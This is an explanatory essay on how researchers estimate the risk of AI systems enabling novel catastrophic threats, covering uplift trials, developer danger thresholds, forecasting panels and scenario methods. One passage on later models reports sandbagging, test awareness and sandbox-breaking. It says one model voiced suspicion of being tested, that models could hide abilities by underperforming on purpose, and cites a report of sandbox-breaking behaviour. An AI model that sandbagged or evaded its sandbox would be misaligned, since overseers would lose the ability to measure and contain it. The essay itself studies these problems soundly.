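Nobody can list the discoveries that are still to come, but a test can use ones that were unknown at some earlier date. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Unlike the AI in the story of the falling apple, this one would have the recorded physics of the time, including the unexplained discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A controlled test would go roughly like this:

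1. Choose a discovery and a date before anyone had published it.
2. Train a new model from the beginning on text from before that date. Telling an existing model to ignore what it knows is not enough.
3. Pose the question without hinting at the answer.
4. Count every attempt, including the wrong ones.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. A library may list a reprint under its original date even though it has a modern preface, or a scanned journal may include later notes. If a training set has 100 billion words and one in a million comes from after the cut-off, it contains 100,000 later words, enough for a book on relativity.

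The examiner can also leak the answer. Asking how to reconcile gravity with special relativity already points to the right problem, and an examiner who picks the one good answer from 10,000 has supplied much of the judgement the test was meant to measure. A failure would be hard to interpret too. The model might be too weak, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model.

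Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind in 2019. They trained a program on the summaries of materials science papers published before various dates, and had it list materials likely to turn heat into electricity. Within five years, scientists were about eight times as likely to study one of its top 50 choices for that use as a randomly chosen unstudied material. The program learned only which words appear in similar contexts, so the literature already contained a few hints of what researchers would do next. But the test didn't measure whether the materials worked, and extending an active line of research is much easier than replacing a theory of gravity.

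More recently, researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained language models only on text from before fixed dates, including 1913, to study history. Researchers could use such models for Hassabis's test, although the existing ones are small by current standards.

A test can also use results that people have obtained but not yet published. Google tried this in 2025 with its "AI co-scientist", which took two days to propose an explanation that José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had been given one of the team's earlier papers, which contained a key part of the answer.

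In the more careful First Proof challenge of February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own research and kept the solutions encrypted. They found that publicly available models confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two were right, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI said that an unreleased model had probably solved at least six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those proofs. OpenAI's staff had also worked with human experts during the week, although the rules allowed no human help with the mathematics. The models were clearly doing more than reproducing memorized solutions, but they couldn't reliably identify which of their proofs were sound. The wider use of Lean has since made that weakness less important.

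Without such precautions, people can mistake retrieval for discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers. Bloom, who keeps the list, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Retrieval still matters for novel threats, as the long-published facts about mirror life suggest.

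### From theorems to dangers

The strongest results are in fields where a computer can easily check an answer, and people disagree about how far that success will spread. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Understanding AI considers the possibility that the skill needed for such a proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

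Both could be partly right, because some dangers are easier to test than others. A new attack on software or cryptography is usually easy to test, so success in mathematics and programming carries over most directly to such attacks. An AI can propose good candidates for a new molecule or organism, but somebody must make and test them, and the calculations that might replace those tests are still too inaccurate for many purposes. The antibody results suggest that the number of tests needed is falling quickly. A danger that works through a whole society or ecosystem may have no small-scale test, so whoever found it could not be sure that it would work.

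Somebody also has to define success. The Riemann hypothesis was a precise statement that a computer could check, but nobody can write such a statement for a threat that nobody has imagined. A broad target may be enough, as it was in the 2022 exercise with toxic molecules. An AI could also find a danger while looking for something useful, as the chemists who discovered the first nerve agents did. It is rarely possible to tell from published successes how often this happens, because a developer that found something dangerous by accident would have good reason to keep it secret.

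## Controlled trials of AI help, and why novel threats escape them

Researchers use controlled trials to measure uplift, which is how much an AI helps a person who wants to cause harm. An AI's own discoveries show what it can find, but they don't measure uplift.

### How an uplift trial works

A simple uplift trial has four parts:

1. The researchers assign people to two groups at random, so that on average neither group is more skilled or more motivated.
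2. One group gets AI help. The comparison group gets what people would otherwise use, usually ordinary internet access.
3. Both groups attempt a harmless task that needs many of the same skills as the dangerous one.
4. The researchers decide what will count as success before they see any results.

The last part prevents researchers from picking out a lucky result. Suppose AI makes no difference and the researchers compare the groups on five unrelated tasks. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent.

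Researchers often report the result as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. This ratio doesn't show how many more people succeed. If AI raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000, the ratio is 10, but only nine more people in a million succeed. If it raises the chance from 10 to 20 per cent, the ratio is 2, but 100,000 more people in a million succeed. For a danger that nobody would find without AI, the rate without it is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

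### Marginal risk

A trial supplies only one part of an estimate of additional danger, which many researchers call marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for the whole estimate. They were writing about general-purpose AI models that anyone can download, and asked how much these increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps:

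1. Specify the threat clearly.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without the models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence of the risk that the models add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An uplift trial belongs to the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues think researchers disagreed so sharply about open models partly because their studies covered different steps. They found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, but expected the risk to change as models and defences developed.

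Nobody can complete the first step for a novel threat, and the next four steps depend on it. The framework is still useful because it shows where an estimate of novel threats has to rely on something other than measurement.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading language models of the time, with some safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together modelled making a virus from its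 genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

On the main measure, four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

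The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would have meant nine or ten successes in the AI group instead of about five.

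After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability of any benefit at about 85 per cent. This analysis is less secure than the main one because they chose it afterwards, but other results also favoured AI. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group got through, and people with AI finished one of the tasks about six days sooner. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, though the trial does not rule out no effect.

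The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had an equipped, stocked laboratory and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But they also couldn't ask an expert or study at home, which made it harder. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organization RAND, explains in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that researchers find it very hard to test the risk of a whole attack, so they rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. She also says that AI might motivate somebody to cause harm. A trial cannot detect that, because the researchers choose the participants and give them the goal.

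### Later models

We can learn little from the trial about the AI systems of late 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most lacked hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that many had asked for wrong materials as well as right ones, and that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

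Much of the failure happened at a stage that people can complete on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and they suggest that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. That is plausible, but nobody in the 2025 trial used a 2026 model, and the 29 participants who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work than the rest.

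Biologists disagree about how much protection comes from tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on this protection. Brent and McKelvey (2025) agree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. But one success doesn't show how many people tried and failed. The trial provides better evidence. Hong and colleagues had expected one task to be hard without a teacher, but 55 per cent of the internet group managed it. Very few completed the whole core sequence, however, so the need for practical skill is probably a much stronger barrier at some steps than at others.

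### Trials with experts

A novice is unlikely to invent a new kind of weapon even with help, so trials relevant to novel threats need expert participants. AI developers have run a few small trials of this kind. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had seven chemists with doctorates work on a problem about new chemical agents with the model's help, while three others used only the internet. Outside experts graded the results. Anthropic reports that the model provided a significant benefit, which participants rated as moderate.

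A trial of ten people can detect only a very large effect. Suppose six of the seven people with AI had succeeded at a task, and only one of the three without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

Another exercise used a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled at using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. This suggests that the model made up for their lack of expertise, but all six teams had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how they would have ranked without it. Even if the six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

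The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The difference is striking, but it compares a measured time with an informed guess, whereas a trial would use a comparison group. Later exercises have also relied on such guesses. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the results of one that Anthropic reported in November 2026 for a later model, Mythos 5.2. Graders thought the teams' work would have taken 15 days without the model, up from about eight with an earlier model, and most participants said they could not have finished in the time available without it.

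### Separate thresholds for novel weapons

Developers use results like these to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and the two largest have separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological":

- **CB-1** covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
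- **CB-2** covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. A well-funded team with the model would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar distinction. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a threat on its own. For High, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a new model doesn't look harmless merely because competing models are already on the market.

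An earlier version of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, reproduced in *CB Threat Models*, applied to a model that could "significantly help" capable groups cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current version doesn't mention COVID-19, so it may cover smaller catastrophes, but it requires that a model be able to substitute for scarce experts rather than help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepts that its models may give the relevant groups significant uplift but says they do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the new wording leaves out other ways a model might help.

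That objection is especially strong for novel threats. A model might notice a danger that every specialist had missed and still be worse than specialists at most of their work. It would not be a substitute for any expert, because no human would have the relevant expertise.

### How experts judged the novelty of a model's ideas

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and said the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and make them more likely to succeed.

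The first was weak original thinking. The model was good at combining and extending published knowledge, but it rarely proposed anything the reviewers considered new. When it went beyond the literature, the reviewers needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. All five teams in one exercise also chose the same broad class of agent, and none produced a plan without critical gaps.

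The second reason was poor judgement. The model made over-optimistic plans, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a request but went ahead anyway. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it didn't know whether they would work.

In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 either. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, its assessors agreed that it was not at the level of a world-leading expert. In November Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but tended to overestimate how new a minor variation was. In the exercise behind that finding, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

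The experts' scores are good evidence that these models do not regularly produce new and workable ideas, but much weaker evidence that they never do. If experts examine 50 ideas and find none that is both new and workable, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, and somebody who asked for 10,000 ideas at that rate would get almost 600 good ones. That person would still have to recognize them, which is hard in biology because there is no automatic check. The experts face the same difficulty. They judge feasibility by what they know, which can mislead them when a device works on an unfamiliar principle, as it misled Rutherford and Leahy.

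The verdicts also lack a measure of success fixed in advance, which every good trial has. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have been enough to cross it. Without a stated score, a developer can decide that each small improvement is not quite enough.

There is little outside confirmation. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, independent reviewers agreed that the September model probably fell short of CB-2, but they had only the published evidence. They noted that the verdict relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. They were also concerned that Anthropic had let outsiders examine some of the model's other risks but had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological abilities.

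### A trial needs a task

A larger trial with more experts would narrow the intervals, but even with random assignment and careful grading, it could test only for dangers that the researchers had already thought of. To design it, they have to choose a specific task, find a harmless version that needs similar skills, and say what counts as success.

The same limit applies even more strictly to tests that a computer can grade, because a question with an answer key is about something people already know. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that question-and-answer tests made up about 40 per cent of the biological risk evaluations that Anthropic published with its models, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

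Barnett and Thiergart explain when testers can generalize from the tasks they set. If a model answers 60 per cent of a random sample of questions correctly, it will probably do about as well on other questions from the same collection. A novel threat does not come from any collection that the testers sampled, so they cannot assume that the score applies to it. Barnett and Thiergart add that a test for misuse is reassuring only if the testers are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Developers can try to arrange this for known threats, for example by giving testers a version without safeguards. But if attackers have a copy of the model, they can remove its safeguards too, and they may think of a threat that the testers overlooked.

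A trial can set a broader task, such as asking experts to find any new way of causing a certain kind of harm. The trial of new chemical agents partly did this. The designers don't need to know the answer, but they still choose the field and the kind of harm, and a grader still has to recognize a good answer without building it. If the trial succeeded completely, it would also produce the dangerous knowledge that people wanted to avoid.

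### General ability as an early warning

Some researchers reply that testers don't need to name the threat, because most novel threats would require the same general abilities. An AI would have to form original hypotheses, plan experiments and manage a long project. Testers can measure each of these abilities on harmless problems. A model that has all three might be able to find new dangers, and one that has none probably won't get far by itself.

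This reply is most convincing for technologies that are reachable by reasoning only in the weak sense, where theory suggests an approach but people or machines must then run a long series of experiments. Such a project can fail if any one requirement is missing. If a model reliably loses track of projects after a few days, that is real evidence that it couldn't run a weapons programme on its own.

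It is less convincing for technologies of the strong kind. The inventors of public-key cryptography needed an original idea, but not a programme of experiments. A narrow system might not even need a general ability to form hypotheses. The drug-discovery software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022 would have failed any test of scientific planning. Its users supplied the aim and it did the search, so a test of the AI alone can miss what a person and an AI can do together.

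An early warning also has to be early. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the general ability may appear only shortly before the dangerous one, or at the same time if one improvement produces both. A better way of prompting a model or connecting it to tools could have that effect without any new training. Suppose that a developer tests its models every t months, that the dangerous ability follows the warning sign by g months, and that safeguards take r months to put in place. If the warning sign can appear at any point between two tests, the chance of being ready in time is

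(g − r) / t

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With tests every six months, a gap of four months and a response that takes one month, the chance is 50 per cent. If the response takes three months, it falls to 17 per cent. If the two abilities arrive together, g is zero and the developer is never ready in time. More frequent tests help with the first problem but not the last, and nobody has measured the gap for a novel threat.

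The tests may also become less informative as models improve. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the model will behave outside tests. A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. Once models pass every easy test, those tests no longer register improvements, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had reached this point by August.

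Anthropic already has a threshold for general research ability, which covers AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. In February 2026 it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models doing this was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR was judging the argument, so its verdict does not mean that the risk was high.

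By November the disagreement was about where the threshold lay. thezvi reports a METR estimate that an internal model similar to Mythos 5.2 was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In June Anthropic had judged that its model had not crossed the threshold, partly because its own rate of progress had not shown a sustained doubling. It judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it either, which thezvi disputes.

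General tests can give a warning, but people may disagree about whether a result is one. The abilities that would cause concern are the same ones that make a model valuable for medicine and engineering, so a developer has a strong reason to wait for more evidence. A government also couldn't tell from the warning whether to prepare for a new pathogen, a new attack on cryptography or something else, because rapid progress in AI research is only a reason to expect faster discovery in general.

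## Scenarios and expert judgement

When researchers can't run a trial, they can describe how a catastrophe might happen or ask experts how likely one is. Both methods are hard to apply to a danger that nobody has thought of.

### The persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen once heard an AI investor complain that people who fear the technology never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen understood the frustration, but he gives three reasons why the detail is missing, which he calls persuasion paradoxes:

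1. A convincing account of how to cause a catastrophe is itself dangerous. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would persuade everybody that such bombs are possible, and would also let people build them.
2. A strong enough warning changes what people do. If somebody in about 1940 had published a truly convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them, and the disaster would not have happened.
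3. Any path to catastrophe that a person can describe in detail does not require superhuman intelligence. Novelists have the same difficulty with characters who are much cleverer than they are.

Researchers already act on the first paradox. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament for 169 forecasters. The organizers kept a question about dangerous pathogens out of the main event and asked it in a separate survey, because they worried about spreading hazardous information, as Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

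The second paradox makes it hard to judge afterwards whether a warning was right. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gives two reasons why the worst outcomes of climate change now look less likely. People have kept emissions lower than they might have been, and scientists have narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4. Lower emissions reduced the danger, while the narrower estimate revealed that it had been smaller all along. If a warning about AI doesn't come true, people will be able to say either that the danger was reduced or that it was always smaller than feared.

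### What could count against the claim

A sceptic can fairly reply that the paradoxes would protect a false claim just as well. Somebody who believed in an imaginary danger could also refuse to give details, credit the warnings for every year without a disaster, and insist that the real path to one lies beyond human understanding. Nielsen accepts that the paradoxes hold whether or not the danger is real, and adds that they obstruct arguments on both sides. The lack of a concrete scenario would be a good reason to doubt a warning of a meteor strike, but it is a weaker reason to doubt a warning about AI, because careful people would keep such a scenario to themselves.

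Under the rule for comparing theories from the falling apple example, the lack of a published recipe for ruin may be only weak evidence that none exist. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody would have published a convincing recipe by now if any exist, and no chance if none do. The fact that nobody has published one then multiplies the odds that they exist by 0.98, which barely changes them.

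A useful test of a claim needs an observation that is much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to find many unsuspected phenomena in existing theories, and most of those should be harmless enough to publish. Suppose that, once AI systems clearly surpass human scientists, the chance of several major surprises in chemistry or biology within ten years is 80 per cent if this claim is true and 30 per cent if it is false. Ten years without such surprises would multiply the odds of the claim by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and reduce a 50 per cent belief in it to 22 per cent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who makes the claim could state their own in advance.

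Specialists can also examine a particular danger in private and publish only their verdict, although a failed search is weak evidence of safety if a better searcher might have succeeded. Sometimes they can publish more, as the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria did. They gave enough detail for critics to question whether the bacteria could find food, without explaining how to make them. The general claim that unknown recipes for ruin exist is much harder to test than any claim about a named danger.

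### A number for the unforeseen

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 30 that unforeseen human-made risks would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. By this he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through an inescapable collapse or tyranny. He separately gave about 1 in 50 for "other" human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change were about 1 in 1,000 each, so he considered the unforeseen risks about 33 times as great as either.

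Ord said he was aiming for the right order of magnitude, and that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen risks, that gives a range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the blogger MichaelA found even this surprisingly precise, because a person may still be unsure of the order of magnitude after years of study.

Unforeseen dangers could be this serious even if smaller disasters of the same kind have not been frequent, because the category mostly concerns technologies that have yet to be invented. This explanation is reasonable, but it rules out using the record of past disasters, one of the few ways to check the figure.

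The 1 in 30 figure also doesn't measure the danger that AI adds, because Ord listed "unaligned artificial intelligence" separately at about 1 in 10. MichaelA could not tell whether that second figure included people who use AI for deliberate destruction. A weapon discovered with AI might count under unaligned AI, unforeseen risks or engineered pandemics. Ord's later review covers climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but not the unforeseen category. It does mention that faster progress in biology may create new risks more quickly and leave people less time to respond, which would be a reason to raise the 1 in 30 figure.

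Asking more people does not necessarily narrow the range of estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 1,321 AI researchers about existential risk from AI. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Many AI models answered the same question, and the middle 90 per cent of their estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The models were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

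### Forecasts with conditions attached

Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. A conditional forecast addresses this objection by giving the probability under stated circumstances. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants then estimated the risk again assuming 13 possible advances in AI, and for some of these, assuming safeguards were also in place.

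| Circumstances | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4 per cent |

In the last row, developers keep their models closed and stop users from bypassing restrictions, and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these medians, AI adds 0.95 percentage points without safeguards and 0.1 with them, so the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

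The question covers any human-caused epidemic, so a forecaster can allow for a pathogen that nobody has described, which the designer of a trial cannot do. But the answer does not separate known pathogens from novel ones, and the safeguards may work less well against novel ones. Microsoft's redesigned proteins showed that screening software can miss a protein it was not built to recognize.

A conditional forecast can also reflect more than the effect of its condition. If AI passes a hard virology test by early 2026, it is probably advancing quickly in other ways too. Forecasters who gave 1.5 per cent may have had all that progress in mind, in which case blocking this one skill would reduce the risk by less than the difference between the first two rows.

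### How accurate the panels have been

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team on the virology test until after 2030, but the Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

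A second check gave the opposite result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report 77 people's predictions of the results of the trial with 153 novices. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Superforecasters were closest, with a median of 16 per cent, while virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted 40 per cent. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but all three groups overestimated how well people with AI would do.

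Forecasters have underestimated AI test scores and overestimated what people would achieve with AI in a laboratory. Raising or lowering every estimate would not correct both errors. A novel biological threat would depend on both scientific skill and practical work, so it is unclear whether a panel's estimate of the threat is likely to be too high or too low.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one causing 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3 per cent, although AI had by then passed the test that the earlier panel had associated with a risk of 1.5 per cent. The two panels had different members, and the second may have known little about the test, but the comparison raises some doubt about whether people revise their estimates as much as they say they will. The middle half of the second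 panel's estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. Sixty-five people answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts. Their median fell to 0.2 per cent, and their estimates were closer together, though not necessarily more accurate.

Forecasters who do well on questions about tests and trials may not do well on rare disasters, and it will take a very long time to find out. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 per cent if the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent, so a decade without one would barely help to distinguish the two risks.

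### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organizers show them the range of answers and the reasons behind them, and anyone can revise their answers. The anonymity is meant to let people change their minds without deferring to the most senior participant.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round survey between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming nobody would take further AI-specific measures and once assuming "pragmatic"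 measures that were worth their cost.

The expert panel judged "dangerous capabilities" to be one of the most serious risks. Its average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5 per cent without further measures (95 per cent interval 16.9 to 26.4) and 12 per cent with pragmatic measures. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts' estimates varied much more widely.

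These numbers look far higher than the Institute's partly because the survey defined catastrophe much more broadly. More than a million deaths counted, but so did financial losses above $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005, and severe damage to democracy or privacy. The survey's format may also have mattered, because people with little evidence tend to spread probability evenly over the options, and an even split among five levels would put 20 per cent on catastrophe. That may help explain why all 24 risks kept at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarize belief rather than measured frequencies, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Williams found a similar difference in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of biological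 risk than specialists did.

Novel threats had no separate category. "Dangerous capabilities" covered weapons development along with deception, political strategy and several other skills. A second category, which got 21 per cent, covered people who use AI for cyberattacks or to develop new or improved weapons. A new biological agent could fall under both, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Neither figure can be divided into known and novel threats. The list of 24 risks also came from 74 published frameworks, so it began with dangers that had already been described.

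### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to add to such lists. They call the usual reliance on past disasters the Lucretius problem, and they divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Their procedure is meant to move events from the last group into the middle one:

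1. One team writes detailed scenarios.
2. A separate team, working like insurance underwriters, estimates how often each would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the teams repeat the exercise.

American insurers already use scenarios to assess terrorism risk. A federal programme has required them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material across part of Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the time of day and the wind, so that insurers can work out which customers would be affected.

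An invented example shows why this might improve on a panel's first impression. The writers imagine that an AI finds a fast way to break a code that many banks use. The underwriters judge that this would happen once in 200 years, stop payments for 30 days and cost $2 billion a day, for a total of $60 billion, or an average of $300 million a year. When they ask why recovery would take 30 days, the writers find that the banks could switch to another system in five, which cuts the average to $50 million a year. With only a single number from an expert, the underwriters would not have seen that assumption. They can also reject an exciting story that depends on too many unlikely steps, and Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency.

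They want the two teams to remain independent, which matters because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may come to find it too convincing. They also suggest using AI systems to help, which could write scenarios quickly, but models that reason in similar ways would leave the same gaps.

The first persuasion paradox limits how much detail the writers can safely include. An insurer can estimate the damage from the Atlanta bomb without knowing how the attackers obtained the material. But estimating how often such attacks will happen requires judging how hard each step is, which is the information an attacker would want.

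Nobody knows how many scenarios remain unimagined either. A method ecologists use to count fish might give a rough estimate. If two independent teams each wrote 40 scenarios and 20 were the same, the estimated total would be 40 × 40 / 20, or 80. The teams would have written 60 different scenarios, so about 20 would be missing. If they had only four in common, the estimated total would be 400. Both totals are probably too low, because obvious scenarios occur to everybody. They also include only scenarios that human teams could have imagined, and the third paradox applies to the rest. Carpenter and colleagues present their procedure as a proposal, supported by a mathematical model of how the estimates would improve.

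### What people leave out and what they overrate

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how people judge an incomplete list of causes. They showed one group a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a final branch for all other problems. This group put about 8 per cent of failures in that branch. A second group saw the same diagram with three of the named causes removed. They should have put about 47 per cent of failures in the "other" branch, but put only 14 per cent there. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

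Any list of AI dangers may be incomplete, and nobody has a complete list to check it against. Experts who work through a list are therefore likely to assign too little probability to novel threats. Ord may have avoided this bias by giving unforeseen risks a large probability of their own, or he may have overcorrected.

Vivid detail causes the opposite error. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would occur. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen, but the forecasters gave it more than three times the probability.

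A detailed scenario about AI can mislead people because each added step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Nielsen has noticed that people who gradually become more worried about AI usually do so because the danger has become more concrete to them, and seldom because of decisive evidence. An underwriter can resist this by estimating the probability of each step separately and multiplying the results. A scenario with five steps, each with an even chance, has a probability of about 3 per cent.

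The two biases affect different estimates, so they don't cancel out. A panel that has just read a gripping scenario about one pathogen may overestimate the risk from that pathogen and underestimate the risk from everything unlisted. To check for this, researchers can ask one group for the total risk of a disaster, whatever its cause, and another group for the risk from each known cause. If the risks from known causes add up to nearly the total or more, the two groups' estimates leave little or no room for unknown causes.

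## Models that turn the evidence into an estimate

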